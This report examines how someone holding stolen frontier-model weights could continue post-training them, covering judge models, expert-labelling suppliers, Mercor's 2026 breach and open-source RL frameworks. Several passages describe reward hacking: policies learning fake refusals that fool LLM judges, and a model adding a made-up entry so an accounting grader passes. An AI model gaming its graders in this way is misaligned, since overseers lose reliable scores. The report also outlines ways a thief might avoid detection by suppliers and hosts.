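Running a trillion-parameter model as the judge would be expensive, but the thief could use it to train a smaller judge. Liu and colleagues found this worked much better when the small judge learned from the large model's reasoning as well as its scores. Judges trained without the reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as often in tests, but policies still learned to exploit them. The thief could read all of the stolen model's reasoning, which a company selling access to the model can hide from its customers.

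The small judge would probably inherit the stolen model's blind spots too. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the policy's fake refusals fooled both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b, even after the researchers added instructions meant to counter the trick. If the stolen model had a similar weakness, checking the results with it would only confirm the inflated scores.

Models from other companies offer a more independent check, and at the price above, having Claude Opus 4.6 grade 300 answers from each checkpoint would cost only about $40. But these models can have the same weakness. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy that had learned to refuse beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90% of creative-writing prompts. Searching for suspicious patterns may work better than asking for another score. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an auditing agent flagged all six exploited runs without information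 about the judge.

Reading a sample of the answers would also have exposed the fake refusals. This kind of check is harder when the answers are expert work that few people can assess. Plesner and colleagues cite a proof that a judge no stronger than the model it grades can at best halve the number of correct labels needed for an evaluation. A thief trying to improve the stolen model beyond its current level would therefore still need reliable labels from a source other than the model.

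## Companies that supply expert labour and training tasks

Frontier developers get many of their labels from companies that pay lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals to write and grade training material. Someone with stolen weights could not easily hire these companies openly, so the difficulty of continuing the training depends partly on how hard the companies are to replace.

### What the labs buy

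| Product | What the supplier delivers | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | A choice between two answers | Training a reward model |
| Expert solution | A worked answer, or a record of a task done well | Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate it |
| Rubric | A weighted list of what a good answer contains | Scoring by a judge model |
| Graded transcript | Marks and comments on one of the model's own attempts | Finding weaknesses and testing judges |
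| Environment | Tasks, graders and a working copy of the software | Reinforcement learning and benchmarks |

Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing started out selling human-labelled data and now also sell environments, as do specialists such as Mechanize, Bespoke Labs and Plato. An employee of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

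One founder said that labs behind the frontier are more interested in expert solutions, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Training a model to imitate a solution requires only one good attempt at the task and no grader. But a model learns little from a solution it could already have produced. A thief with a top model would therefore gain less from expert solutions than a trailing lab does.

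### One order from start to finish

Suppose a developer's model answers questions about accounting theory correctly but makes mistakes when it closes a company's books at the end of the month. The developer orders 300 tasks, which would cost between $60,000 and $600,000 at the prices given earlier. One researcher told Barber and Denain of contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, and a founder said contracts often reach seven figures per quarter.

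The order begins with a specification, which describes the software, the files, the mistakes the developer has seen and what counts as a correct result. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by Mercor's chief executive (Foody, 2026), distinguishes knowing how a task is done from knowing how a specific company does it. For example, an accountant knows that December's electricity belongs in December's accounts even if the bill arrives in January, but only the company's rules determine who has to approve a correction. The specification has to cover both kinds of knowledge, or the experts will write tasks with different ideas of the right answer.

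The supplier then recruits accountants. The developer is paying largely for speed, since a supplier can staff a project faster than the developer could hire. Environment builders say that writing good tasks depends more on knowledge of the field and skill at prompting than on knowledge of machine learning. A heavy user of AI models may have a better sense than a researcher of which tasks are difficult for the models.

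The developer's model then attempts a pilot set of perhaps 30 tasks, 64 or 128 times each. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success on each task, to show that it is possible. But a model that solves a task 2% of the time has a 27% chance of failing all 64 attempts. So if the model never solves a task, a second accountant solves it without seeing the first one's answer. The developer also wants a range of difficulty, so that tasks the model cannot do yet become useful later in the run.

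The developer reads the successful attempts to see how the model earned its reward. Suppose the grader checks only that the totals agree, and the model has learned to add one made-up entry that balances the books. The supplier would then rewrite the grader to check individual entries, add a rule to the specification and apply it to the other 270 tasks. The supplier also has to check that its contractors are not using a language model to write the tasks.

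The second order includes the new rule from the start. After a year of such orders, the two companies have a long list of known cheats, a group of reviewers whose judgement the developer trusts and a record of which kinds of task improved the model. This knowledge shapes the finished dataset but is not written down in it. A new buyer with equally good accountants would still have to discover the balancing trick for itself. Quality control also seems to limit the suppliers' growth. One founder said revenue was limited mainly by how hard it was to produce more tasks at the required standard.

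### The market in 2026

The most detailed recent figures are for Mercor, from a financial document that The Information obtained in July 2026 and 茄子 (2026) summarized in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop foundation models. June alone brought in over a quarter of the half-year total, a rate equivalent to $2 billion a year. Mercor told investors to expect an annual rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026.

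Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which came to roughly $410 million in six months, or $2.3 million a day. Foody describes a network of more than five million experts who are paid to train AI models, but $410 million would be only about $80 for each of five million people. Most of them must have done little or no work in that period, so the network is better understood as a list of people Mercor can call on. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

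Figures for its competitors are older. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale AI and about $300 million for Turing. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* estimates Scale's revenue at $1.5 billion, but that is an annualised rate at the end of 2024, when the company was growing quickly. Most of the specialist environment companies are young and privately owned, and contract sizes are a better guide to their business than the few revenue figures that have been published.

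The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed a budget of more than $1 billion for environments over the next year. Neither Barber and Denain nor the later coverage of Mercor gives a figure for what Anthropic actually spent. According to the Mercor document, the company sold about $560 million of services of all kinds to all model developers combined in the first half of 2026. A $1 billion environment budget at one lab would therefore have been very large for this market, though by the summer it was no longer out of proportion. It would still be small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

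Developers are also doing more of this work themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain of "substantially more in-housing", which lets developers avoid paying the supplier's margin and keep their training priorities confidential. Exclusive contracts protect those priorities only partly, because they stop the supplier from selling the same tasks to a competitor, but the supplier still knows what the developer asked for.

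### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, Mercor lost some of its data through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to different companies' AI models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the attack to a hacking group called TeamPCP. The group first tampered with Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's login. It then published two malicious versions of the library, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. Both collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys to other systems. Version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even in programs that did not use LiteLLM.

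The malicious versions were probably released before 27 March, the date The Next Web gives. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says the intruder was in the company's systems from 24 to 30 March, and *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) records that LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions on 25 March. The intruder reportedly got into Mercor's network with a stolen login for Tailscale, which provides remote access to private networks. Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, then claimed to have the data.

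| | Confirmed by Mercor | Claimed or reported by others |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | An intruder downloaded data | About 4 terabytes |
| Contents | Sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents |
| People affected | No total published | More than 40,000, according to a class action |
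| Customers' information | "Very limited" impact | Records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its reinforcement learning pipelines |

Mercor's account of the experts and customers comes from a statement it published on 25 June, after its investigation ended (Mercor, 2026). The claims about file sizes come from Lapsus$, which had a reason to exaggerate but did publish samples. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, lists what appeared to be Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

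The two accounts are partly compatible. The class action's figure of 40,000 people could be right and Mercor could still call the number limited, because 40,000 would be less than 1% of its network.

The last row matters most for stolen weights but is the least certain. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) includes the Anthropic and Meta records among the stolen data, but Mercor has not confirmed this and attributes the limited impact to many customers running the work on their own platforms. However, the amount of customer data is a poor measure of the damage. A guide to labelling dangerous requests might be only a few pages long, but it would be worth far more to a competitor than a terabyte of interviews.

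*Wired* first reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after a data breach. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. The Next Web also mentions investigations at Anthropic and Google, though Anthropic had not commented publicly. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* later reported that Meta had ended the relationship after a security review.

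Mercor's account of its customers is harder to reconcile with this. In June the company reported that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. In July, Foody told Lazarus that every one of the "Magnificent Seven" large technology companies except Tesla was a customer, which would include Meta. Either Foody was counting a former customer, or some part of Meta was still buying from Mercor.

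Mercor faced at least seven class actions by late April, according to *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Plaintiffs object to the loss of personal data and to software that took screenshots of contractors' computers while they worked. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative.

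Mercor kept growing after the breach. According to Foody, its annualised revenue doubled in the four months to July. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). The labs that stayed may have found little of importance in the stolen files, or they may have had no other supplier of that size.

On 21 October, LiteLLM's release system published another malicious version, which also stole credentials. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that the precautions it had added after March did not prevent this.

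### Leaks through owners and employees

A supplier can expose a developer's methods without being hacked. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion, which gave one lab a large stake in a company that worked for its rivals. Sacra says customers had been giving Scale unreleased model outputs, safety data, rubrics and plans. Google, which had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, pulled back, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with the company. Scale lost this business over the possibility that Meta could see customers' files, without proof that it had seen any.

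Employees who change jobs may also take confidential documents with them. In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale employee who had joined it, alleging that he had taken more than 100 confidential documents. Mercor replied that it had no interest in Scale's trade secrets and had never opened the files. The complaint mostly concerned Scale's strategy for its customers, so it is weaker evidence about training methods than the reported Anthropic and Meta records. But a document about how to serve a lab probably describes what the lab wants, which can reveal what the lab is training its models to do.

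These cases suggest that a developer's training methods can leak even if its weights are secure. The specification, the rubrics and the notes on past mistakes exist outside the lab, sometimes at a company that works for several competitors. These records would be especially useful to a thief who already had the weights, because they describe the skills the developer was trying to add.

### Replacing the suppliers

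The options open to the holder of a stolen model differ greatly depending on whether it is a state, a company or a criminal group. A Chinese developer can use China's own data-labelling industry, and may soon be able to order from Mercor as well. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants Chinese model developers as clients. If it does so, a Chinese company with a legitimate model would have an ordinary reason to buy expert tasks. Mercor evidently expects such companies to pay for its service despite the local alternatives, which suggests that those alternatives are not yet as good for some kinds of work.

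A company secretly training a stolen model could also buy through intermediaries, and the suppliers' own plans make these harder to detect. A new customer stands out when a supplier sells only to a dozen well-known labs, but Mercor now wants to sell to businesses in every industry, many of which will train open models for their own use. Their orders would look much like those for a stolen model, and a customer that works on its own platform does not have to show the supplier which model it is using. Very large orders would still attract attention, as would requests for tasks far too hard for any open model.

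The cheaper tasks that a supplier sells to several labs are worse value for a thief, because the original developer may have already bought them and trained the model on them.

A large organization could use its own staff. If experts cost $50 to $100 an hour, the $410 million that Mercor paid its contractors in six months would cover 4,000 to 8,000 people working full time. That work served all of Mercor's customers, so matching what one lab buys would take fewer people. A government or large company has that many professionals, although taking them off their normal work would be expensive and hard to keep secret. A criminal group does not have that many. The organization would also need people to write the specifications and check the results, which suppliers find hardest to expand.

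Models can do some of this work. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to Foody, so part of what a supplier sells is already a model's output. Those salaries exclude contractors' pay, which is the company's largest cost. Reflection, which 茄子 lists among Mercor's customers, found that its own pipelines could produce enough good command-line tasks, as described earlier. Coding tasks can be checked by running them, but an automatically written accounting task still needs an accountant to decide whether the answer is right, at least until the buyer has a judge it can trust.

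Leaked records could reduce even that requirement, because a new team with a developer's rubrics and labelling guides could start from the developer's standards without working them out. Within days of the breach, Lapsus$ was auctioning what it said were Mercor's files.

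## What open-source frameworks can do at a trillion parameters

Expert tasks have to come from suppliers or staff, but anyone can download much of the software that runs the training loop. It is harder to tell how well that software would work with a stolen frontier model, because a framework may list a model as supported after little testing. RadixArk acknowledges this about its own framework, Miles, where "supported" can mean a complete run at full size, an automated test on a copy with fewer layers, or only tests of separate pieces of code, depending on the model.

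Actual runs are better evidence. A run can show that the code works, that it uses the hardware efficiently, that training stays stable for weeks, or that it produces a frontier model. Most public runs at this size show only that the code works and is reasonably fast.

### The libraries in March 2026

Hugging Face found that most of the 16 libraries it surveyed send new weights with NCCL, Nvidia's software for moving data between GPUs. Eight coordinate their parts with Ray, which runs programs across a cluster and can restart parts that crash.

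Fewer libraries could train large mixture-of-experts models efficiently. This requires expert parallelism, which places different experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts. Hugging Face named six libraries that handled this correctly: verl, slime, Miles, ROLL, NeMo-RL and prime-rl. The actual number is probably higher, since its own comparison table also lists AReaL, ART and SkyRL as supporting expert parallelism. Four others could load such models, but they gathered every expert for every pass, which loses the benefit of using only a few experts per token.

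At the time of the survey, few libraries could train adapters, which are small add-ons to a frozen model, on the experts. The generator software SGLang had only unfinished code for running these adapters. Four months later, it could run them on all 896 experts in each expert layer of Kimi K3.

### Runs that updated all the weights

Prime Intellect used version 0.6.0 of its library prime-rl to train GLM-5 on software-engineering tasks. The run used 28 H200 machines, or 224 GPUs at the usual eight per machine. Each step used 256 rollouts and took under five minutes, so each rollout took at most 4.4 GPU-minutes, which costs about 22 cents at the $3 per GPU-hour used earlier. At five minutes per step, producing as many rollouts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run would take 72 days and cost about $1.2 million.

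Prime Intellect did not publish scores for the trained model. It also lists fault tolerance as future work, and a 72-day run on 224 GPUs would almost certainly need it.

RadixArk trained the newer GLM-5.2 on 64 GB300s, using half of them for generation. The optimizer state came to 279 gigabytes per training GPU, more than the GPU could hold, so Miles streamed it from local disks. The average reward on command-line tasks rose from 0.438 to 0.556 over 100 steps, or about seven hours at the median step time. RadixArk does not call this a measured improvement, because a single run cannot distinguish it from chance.

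Songlin Jiang says that updating every weight of Kimi K2 Thinking with verl requires at least 288 A100s, an older type of GPU, even with text limited to about 4,000 tokens. That limit is far too low for most coding agents. Jiang gives only this hardware requirement, not a result.

*Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes full training of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model at Applied Compute, which sells training as a service. Within a day, and in 50 steps, the coding agent matched the performance that a model with about 300 billion parameters had reached in several days. The paper does not give the scores or the number of GPUs.

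They also describe problems they had with a new architecture. When SGLang loads Kimi K3, it multiplies two sets of weights together and stores the product. Each update replaced the weights but left the old product in place, which silently corrupted the rollouts. A full checkpoint took up 28 terabytes and would have taken 75 to 90 minutes to save at the speed they had seen on shared storage. Bypassing the operating system's file cache made saving 2.2 to 4.4 times as fast.

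Two other runs trained trillion-parameter models for mathematics and reasoning. Inclusion AI trained Ring-1T in 2025 on its own system, ASystem, which includes the open-source library AReaL. Each step used 480 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt. Inclusion AI mentions thousands of GPUs but gives neither an exact number nor a step time. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run that used AReaL on 320 H200s to train a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Some of that team had worked on Ring-1T.

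### Why adapters are an easier problem

The usual adapter method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each large matrix of weights W and trains two thin matrices beside it. Leaving out a scaling factor, the layer then uses

W + B × A

If W is 7,000 by 7,000, it contains 49 million numbers. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain 448,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Songlin Jiang estimates that a rank-32 adapter for all of Kimi K2 has 32 billion parameters, or about 3% of the model. The share is higher than in the example above because Kimi K2's experts consist of smaller matrices.

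Most of the saving is in memory. RadixArk's figures work out to 12 bytes of optimizer state per parameter, and the BF16 weights take another 2. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs about 14 terabytes, before counting gradients and the memory needed to process text. With an adapter, the frozen model can stay in a 4-bit format:

1 trillion × 0.5 bytes + 32 billion × 14 bytes ≈ 0.95 terabytes

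Eight B200s have roughly 1.5 terabytes of memory, so this can fit on one machine. The trainer sends only the adapter to the generators. If the training method needs a reference copy of the original model, the trainer can get one by switching the adapter off.

SphereLab, a research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, built the open-source framework Orbit around this idea. According to XYZ Labs' *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*, Orbit trained an adapter for Kimi K2.6 for about 200 steps on one machine with eight B200s, and reward and test accuracy rose. A run on the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4-Pro was stable but did not meaningfully raise scores, because the model was already strong on the training problems. Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with GLM-5.

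LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports a more striking result from the adapter run on Kimi K3. The model solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME before training and 23 after. But both training and testing cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, and a correct solution that ran longer counted as wrong. Kimi K2.6, an older and smaller model, scores 96.4% on the 2026 AIME, so much of the gain probably came from learning to finish sooner.

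Adapter training can still go wrong. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes an attempt on two machines with eight B200s each. At first the 4-bit model did not fit in memory. Then every GPU in the expert-parallel group loaded the same block of the adapter's experts without raising an error. The reward later collapsed, and the standard remedies did not help until the team removed a regularization term, a part of the training objective normally meant to keep learning stable.

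An adapter also limits what training can change, since a rank-32 adapter can alter each matrix in at most 32 independent directions. Songlin Jiang argues that a small change to a much stronger model can be better than fully training a weaker one. That tradeoff would suit a thief, whose main asset is a very strong model. But none of these adapter runs lasted much beyond 200 steps, so they don't show how much ability an adapter could add over thousands of steps.

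| Run | Weights trained | Hardware | Longest rollout, in tokens | Rollouts per step | Step time | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, GLM-5 | All | 28 H200 machines | 131,000 | 256 | Under 5 minutes | Runs efficiently |
| RadixArk, GLM-5.2 | All | 64 GB300s | 65,536 | 64 | 263 seconds | Runs efficiently |
| Feng and Bertoncini, Kimi K3 | All | – | – | – | Under 29 minutes | Runs for a day |
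| Inclusion AI, Ring-1T | All | – | 65,536 | 3,840 | – | Produced a model near the 2025 frontier in mathematics |
| Tang and colleagues, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero | All | 320 H200s | 4,000, rising to 64,000 | 16 per prompt | – | Stable for thousands of steps |
| LMSYS, Kimi K3 | Adapter | 64 GB300s | 4,096 | 64 | About 12 minutes | Runs for 12 hours |
| XYZ Labs, Kimi K2.6 with Orbit | Adapter | 8 B200s | – | – | – | Runs on one machine |

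A dash means that the source gives no figure.

### Staying stable for weeks

Tang and colleagues provide the best public evidence of a long run. They doubled the maximum rollout length every 800 steps, from 4,000 tokens to 64,000, so this stage must have lasted more than 3,200 steps. Even at five minutes per step, 3,200 steps would take 11 days.

In tests on a 104-billion-parameter model, training collapsed within about 800 steps when the ratio in the update did not account for the difference between the trainer's and the generator's probabilities. IcePop delayed the collapse until about step 2,700. Training remained stable when Tang and colleagues divided the trainer's current probability by the one the generator had recorded. Training also needed a penalty for drifting from a reference copy, because the reward crashed without it.

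After the first stage, Tang and colleagues collected the model's shortest correct solutions, had the model trim them, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the result. This shortened the answers and removed the accumulated numerical mismatch, so they could continue training without the drift penalty. A thief with only the finished model could not restart from the pretrained one, but fine-tuning the finished model on its own trimmed solutions might have a similar effect.

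### Producing a frontier model

Ring-2.5-1T-Zero trained stably but still scored below the best models. After the second stage, it scored 92.5% on the 2026 AIME and 72.7% on a set of olympiad-style problems, while GPT-5.5 scored 98.3% and 91.4%. Tang and colleagues wanted to see what reinforcement learning could do without fine-tuning on human solutions, so these scores are not the best that AReaL could achieve.

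Ring-1T came closer when it was released. It scored 93.4% on the 2025 AIME, about one point behind GPT-5. It was ten points behind GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and Inclusion AI acknowledges that it had not trained the model well in tool use.

The strongest example is slime, the framework Z.ai uses to train its GLM models. *slime* (Zhu, Xie, Lv and contributors, 2025) lists six releases trained with it, from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.2, and SemiAnalysis also links it to GLM-5.3, from August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3* (Z.ai, 2026), GLM-5.3 has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training. It scored 50% higher than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own coding benchmark and more than twice as high on benchmarks for exploiting software flaws. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* places the model roughly at the frontier of agentic coding at the time, ahead of Claude Fable 5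 or GPT-5.6-Sol on some benchmarks.

This is close to what a thief would attempt, since Z.ai kept the same base and improved the model through further post-training. But Z.ai had its own task library and a team that had already trained several versions. SemiAnalysis reports that system improvements for GLM-5.3 more than doubled training speed and kept the trainer's and generator's log-probabilities within about one ten-millionth of each other. Someone who downloads slime might not get all of those improvements, but the framework has evidently been good enough to train a frontier coding model.

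### Microsoft's own system

Microsoft AI built its own framework, Rocket, to train MAI-Thinking-1 because, it says, the available open-source frameworks could not support asynchronous training across several thousand GPUs. It cites papers from 2020 to 2024 on TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, so its judgement may not apply to newer frameworks. Rocket still relies on some open-source software, including Ray and SGLang.

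Its largest job used 4,864 GB300s, with 4,096 generating rollouts and 768 training. That is about 15 times as many GPUs as Tang and colleagues used, and of a newer type. At this size, generators crash, hang or slow down regularly, so Rocket handles failures in several ways:

- Each generator server tests itself and restarts if it is unhealthy.
- The router stops sending work to failing servers and tests them before using them again.
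- If a request fails partway through, Rocket sends it to another server, so the rollout survives.
- A monitor restarts the whole job if too many parts have died.
- Another monitor checks for jobs that have stopped making progress even though every part appears to be running.

Public frameworks have some of these features. AReaL, for example, can detect errors, retry and recover automatically. But of the runs in the table, only Ring-1T is reported to have used thousands of GPUs, and it ran on Inclusion AI's ASystem, which includes AReaL.

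RadixArk's run on 64 GPUs could reuse earlier computation for 96% of an agent's history, nearly as much as the 97% to 98% in Microsoft AI's production runs.

Rocket's scale did not produce a better coding model either. MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI trained with Rocket, scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and 46.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while GLM-5.1, which Z.ai trained with slime, scored 58.4% and 69.0%. Microsoft AI did not train on environments like Terminal-Bench's and avoided learning from other companies' models, so the gap reflects data and training choices more than software. Still, the scores suggest that a company-built system is not what sets frontier coding models apart.

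### Renting the training system

A team can also pay another company to run the training infrastructure. Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers write their own training loop while the company runs the model on its GPUs. Tinker launched in 2025 with adapter training for a list of open models. Fireworks, which Cursor used for part of Composer's training, also sells infrastructure for reinforcement learning. Songlin Jiang describes MinT, a similar service that has handled models up to Kimi K2. The customer decides what to train and how to evaluate it, and MinT schedules the processors, stores the model and recovers from failures. Applied Compute goes further by offering full training of Kimi K3.

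These services could save a thief months of engineering, but the thief would have to give the host the stolen weights. The host could then examine the model, see what the customer was training it to do, and close the account. An unfamiliar architecture would attract attention even sooner, because the host's engineers would have to add support for it. Feng and Bertoncini had to rebuild parts of their system for Kimi K3, even though Moonshot had published the model.

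A thief would be better off downloading slime or Miles and renting plain GPUs than using a training service, because the GPU rental company would see less. Slime can run the generators on different GPU models from the trainer, or even on another manufacturer's hardware, and send updates through shared storage. Low-precision formats also reduce the number of machines needed. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) reports that training a model to work with 4-bit weights lets one machine generate rollouts for a model of about a terabyte.

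### What closed labs do not publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish how large their reinforcement learning jobs are, how long they run or how often they fail. The projection of $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026 does not separate reinforcement learning from pretraining and experiments.

Figures from other companies give some idea of the possible gap. Hugging Face reports that MiniMax's in-house system Forge, which trained MiniMax-M2.5, used more than 100,000 different agent programs and environments and processed on the order of millions of samples a day. Prime Intellect's GLM-5 run would produce about 74,000 rollouts a day at five minutes per step. The two are only roughly comparable because a sample may be smaller than a complete rollout. If the closed labs run jobs of Forge's size or larger on trillion-parameter models, they have probably had to solve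 problems that users of the public frameworks have not yet faced.

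## Cursor's Composer models, trained from another company's weights

The closest lawful parallel to someone who steals weights is a company that keeps training another developer's finished model without that developer's systems. Cursor made Composer 2 this way from Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor planned to unveil Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026).

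The next day, Willison (2026) quoted a statement from Moonshot that confirmed reports that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5 and described the arrangement as an authorized commercial partnership. Outsiders had evidently recognized the model's origin within about a day, so a thief who offered a retrained model to the public might not be able to hide its source.

### Pretraining first, then reinforcement learning

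Cursor considered three open models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It ignored their scores as coding agents because reinforcement learning can change those drastically. Instead, it tested whether each model knew facts that earlier Composer models had needed to look up, whether it could work out a file's contents after many edits, and how well it predicted Cursor's private code. Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% of the factual questions and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 68.9%, but DeepSeek did better than Kimi on the other two tests. Cursor chose Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

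Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from, scored 36.0% on CursorBench, a private benchmark drawn from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. Cursor's existing model, Composer 1.5, scored 44.2%.

Cursor began with continued pretraining on a large dataset that was mostly code. It used most of this stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 256,000, and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. To test whether this stage helped, Cursor gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The better a checkpoint predicted Cursor's code before reinforcement learning, the higher its reward after a fixed number of steps. Three checkpoints of one small model are limited evidence, but they suggest that someone who had only Cursor's reinforcement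 learning recipe would get worse results than someone who also had its recipe for continued pretraining.

The reinforcement learning stage updated all the weights. Besides correctness, Cursor rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and it added new rewards when the model picked up bad habits. At one point the model began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. The reward also included a penalty for effort:

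C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Cursor does not give their values. If k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, going from 3 to 8 units of effort raises the penalty by 2, while going from 99 to 104 raises it by only about 0.5. The model therefore learns to finish easy requests quickly without stopping too early on hard ones.

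Borrowed software can cause problems even in smaller choices, such as how to estimate the gap between the policy and a reference model. Training uses this estimate to penalize the policy for drifting from the reference. Let r be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. Many open-source libraries average (r − 1) − log r over the tokens, which works well while the models are close. But a token with r = 20 contributes about 16, so a few such tokens can dominate the average. Cursor uses −log r, to which the same token contributes about −3.

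Rollouts could also be longer than the model's context window. When the window filled up, the model summarized its work and continued from the summary. Every token in the chain, including those in the summaries, received the final reward. Training therefore discouraged summaries that left out important information.

### What the training added

Cursor tested Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 in its own harness, and also lists the scores that Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5.

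| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug reports in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 did in Cursor's test, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5. Cursor describes the two models as similar on this benchmark. Cursor's prompt told each model to solve the issue and gave no advice about writing or running tests. Compared with their developers' own tests, two Anthropic models scored 2.0 and 2.4 points lower in this set-up, GLM-5 scored 6.4 points lower, and Kimi K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower. Much of Composer 2's gain may therefore be ability that Kimi K2.5 already had but could not fully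 use in an unfamiliar harness. Someone running a stolen model in a new harness could easily mistake the recovery of existing ability for an improvement on the original model.

The Terminal-Bench gain is more convincing, since Composer 2 beat even Moonshot's figure by 10.9 points. The gain is largest on CursorBench, but Cursor wrote that benchmark, built the harness and trained the model in that harness. CursorBench tasks look more like real work than those in most public benchmarks. The typical reference solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and the instructions are much shorter.

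Reinforcement learning also seems to have done more than make the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. That alone would have raised the average score but left the best of several attempts about the same, and in Cursor's run both rose throughout training. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to continue training another developer's model, but Cursor had just trained the model on a great deal of new code, and reinforcement learning may have been drawing on that.

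### From Composer 2 to Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5 followed two months later, in May 2026, built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Comparing the two Composers is more useful than comparing with Kimi, because Cursor had already trained Composer 2 in its own harness, so a further gain can't come simply from adapting to that harness.

Cursor's July 2026 results use one version of the benchmark, CursorBench 3.1, for all of these models. This version added questions about understanding, planning and reviewing code, so its scores aren't comparable with the 36.0 and 61.3 above.

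| Model | Developer | CursorBench 3.1 | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 31.9% | 9,446 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 47.6% | 24,783 |
| Composer 2 | Cursor | 52.2% | 14,163 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Moonshot | 52.7% | 32,902 |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | 63.2% | 15,152 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high effort | OpenAI | 64.3% | 17,905 |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 72.9% | 63,842 |

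Composer 2.5 gained 11 points over Composer 2 while using only 7% more tokens, so it did not improve just by working longer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* also puts Composer 2.5's performance close to that of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

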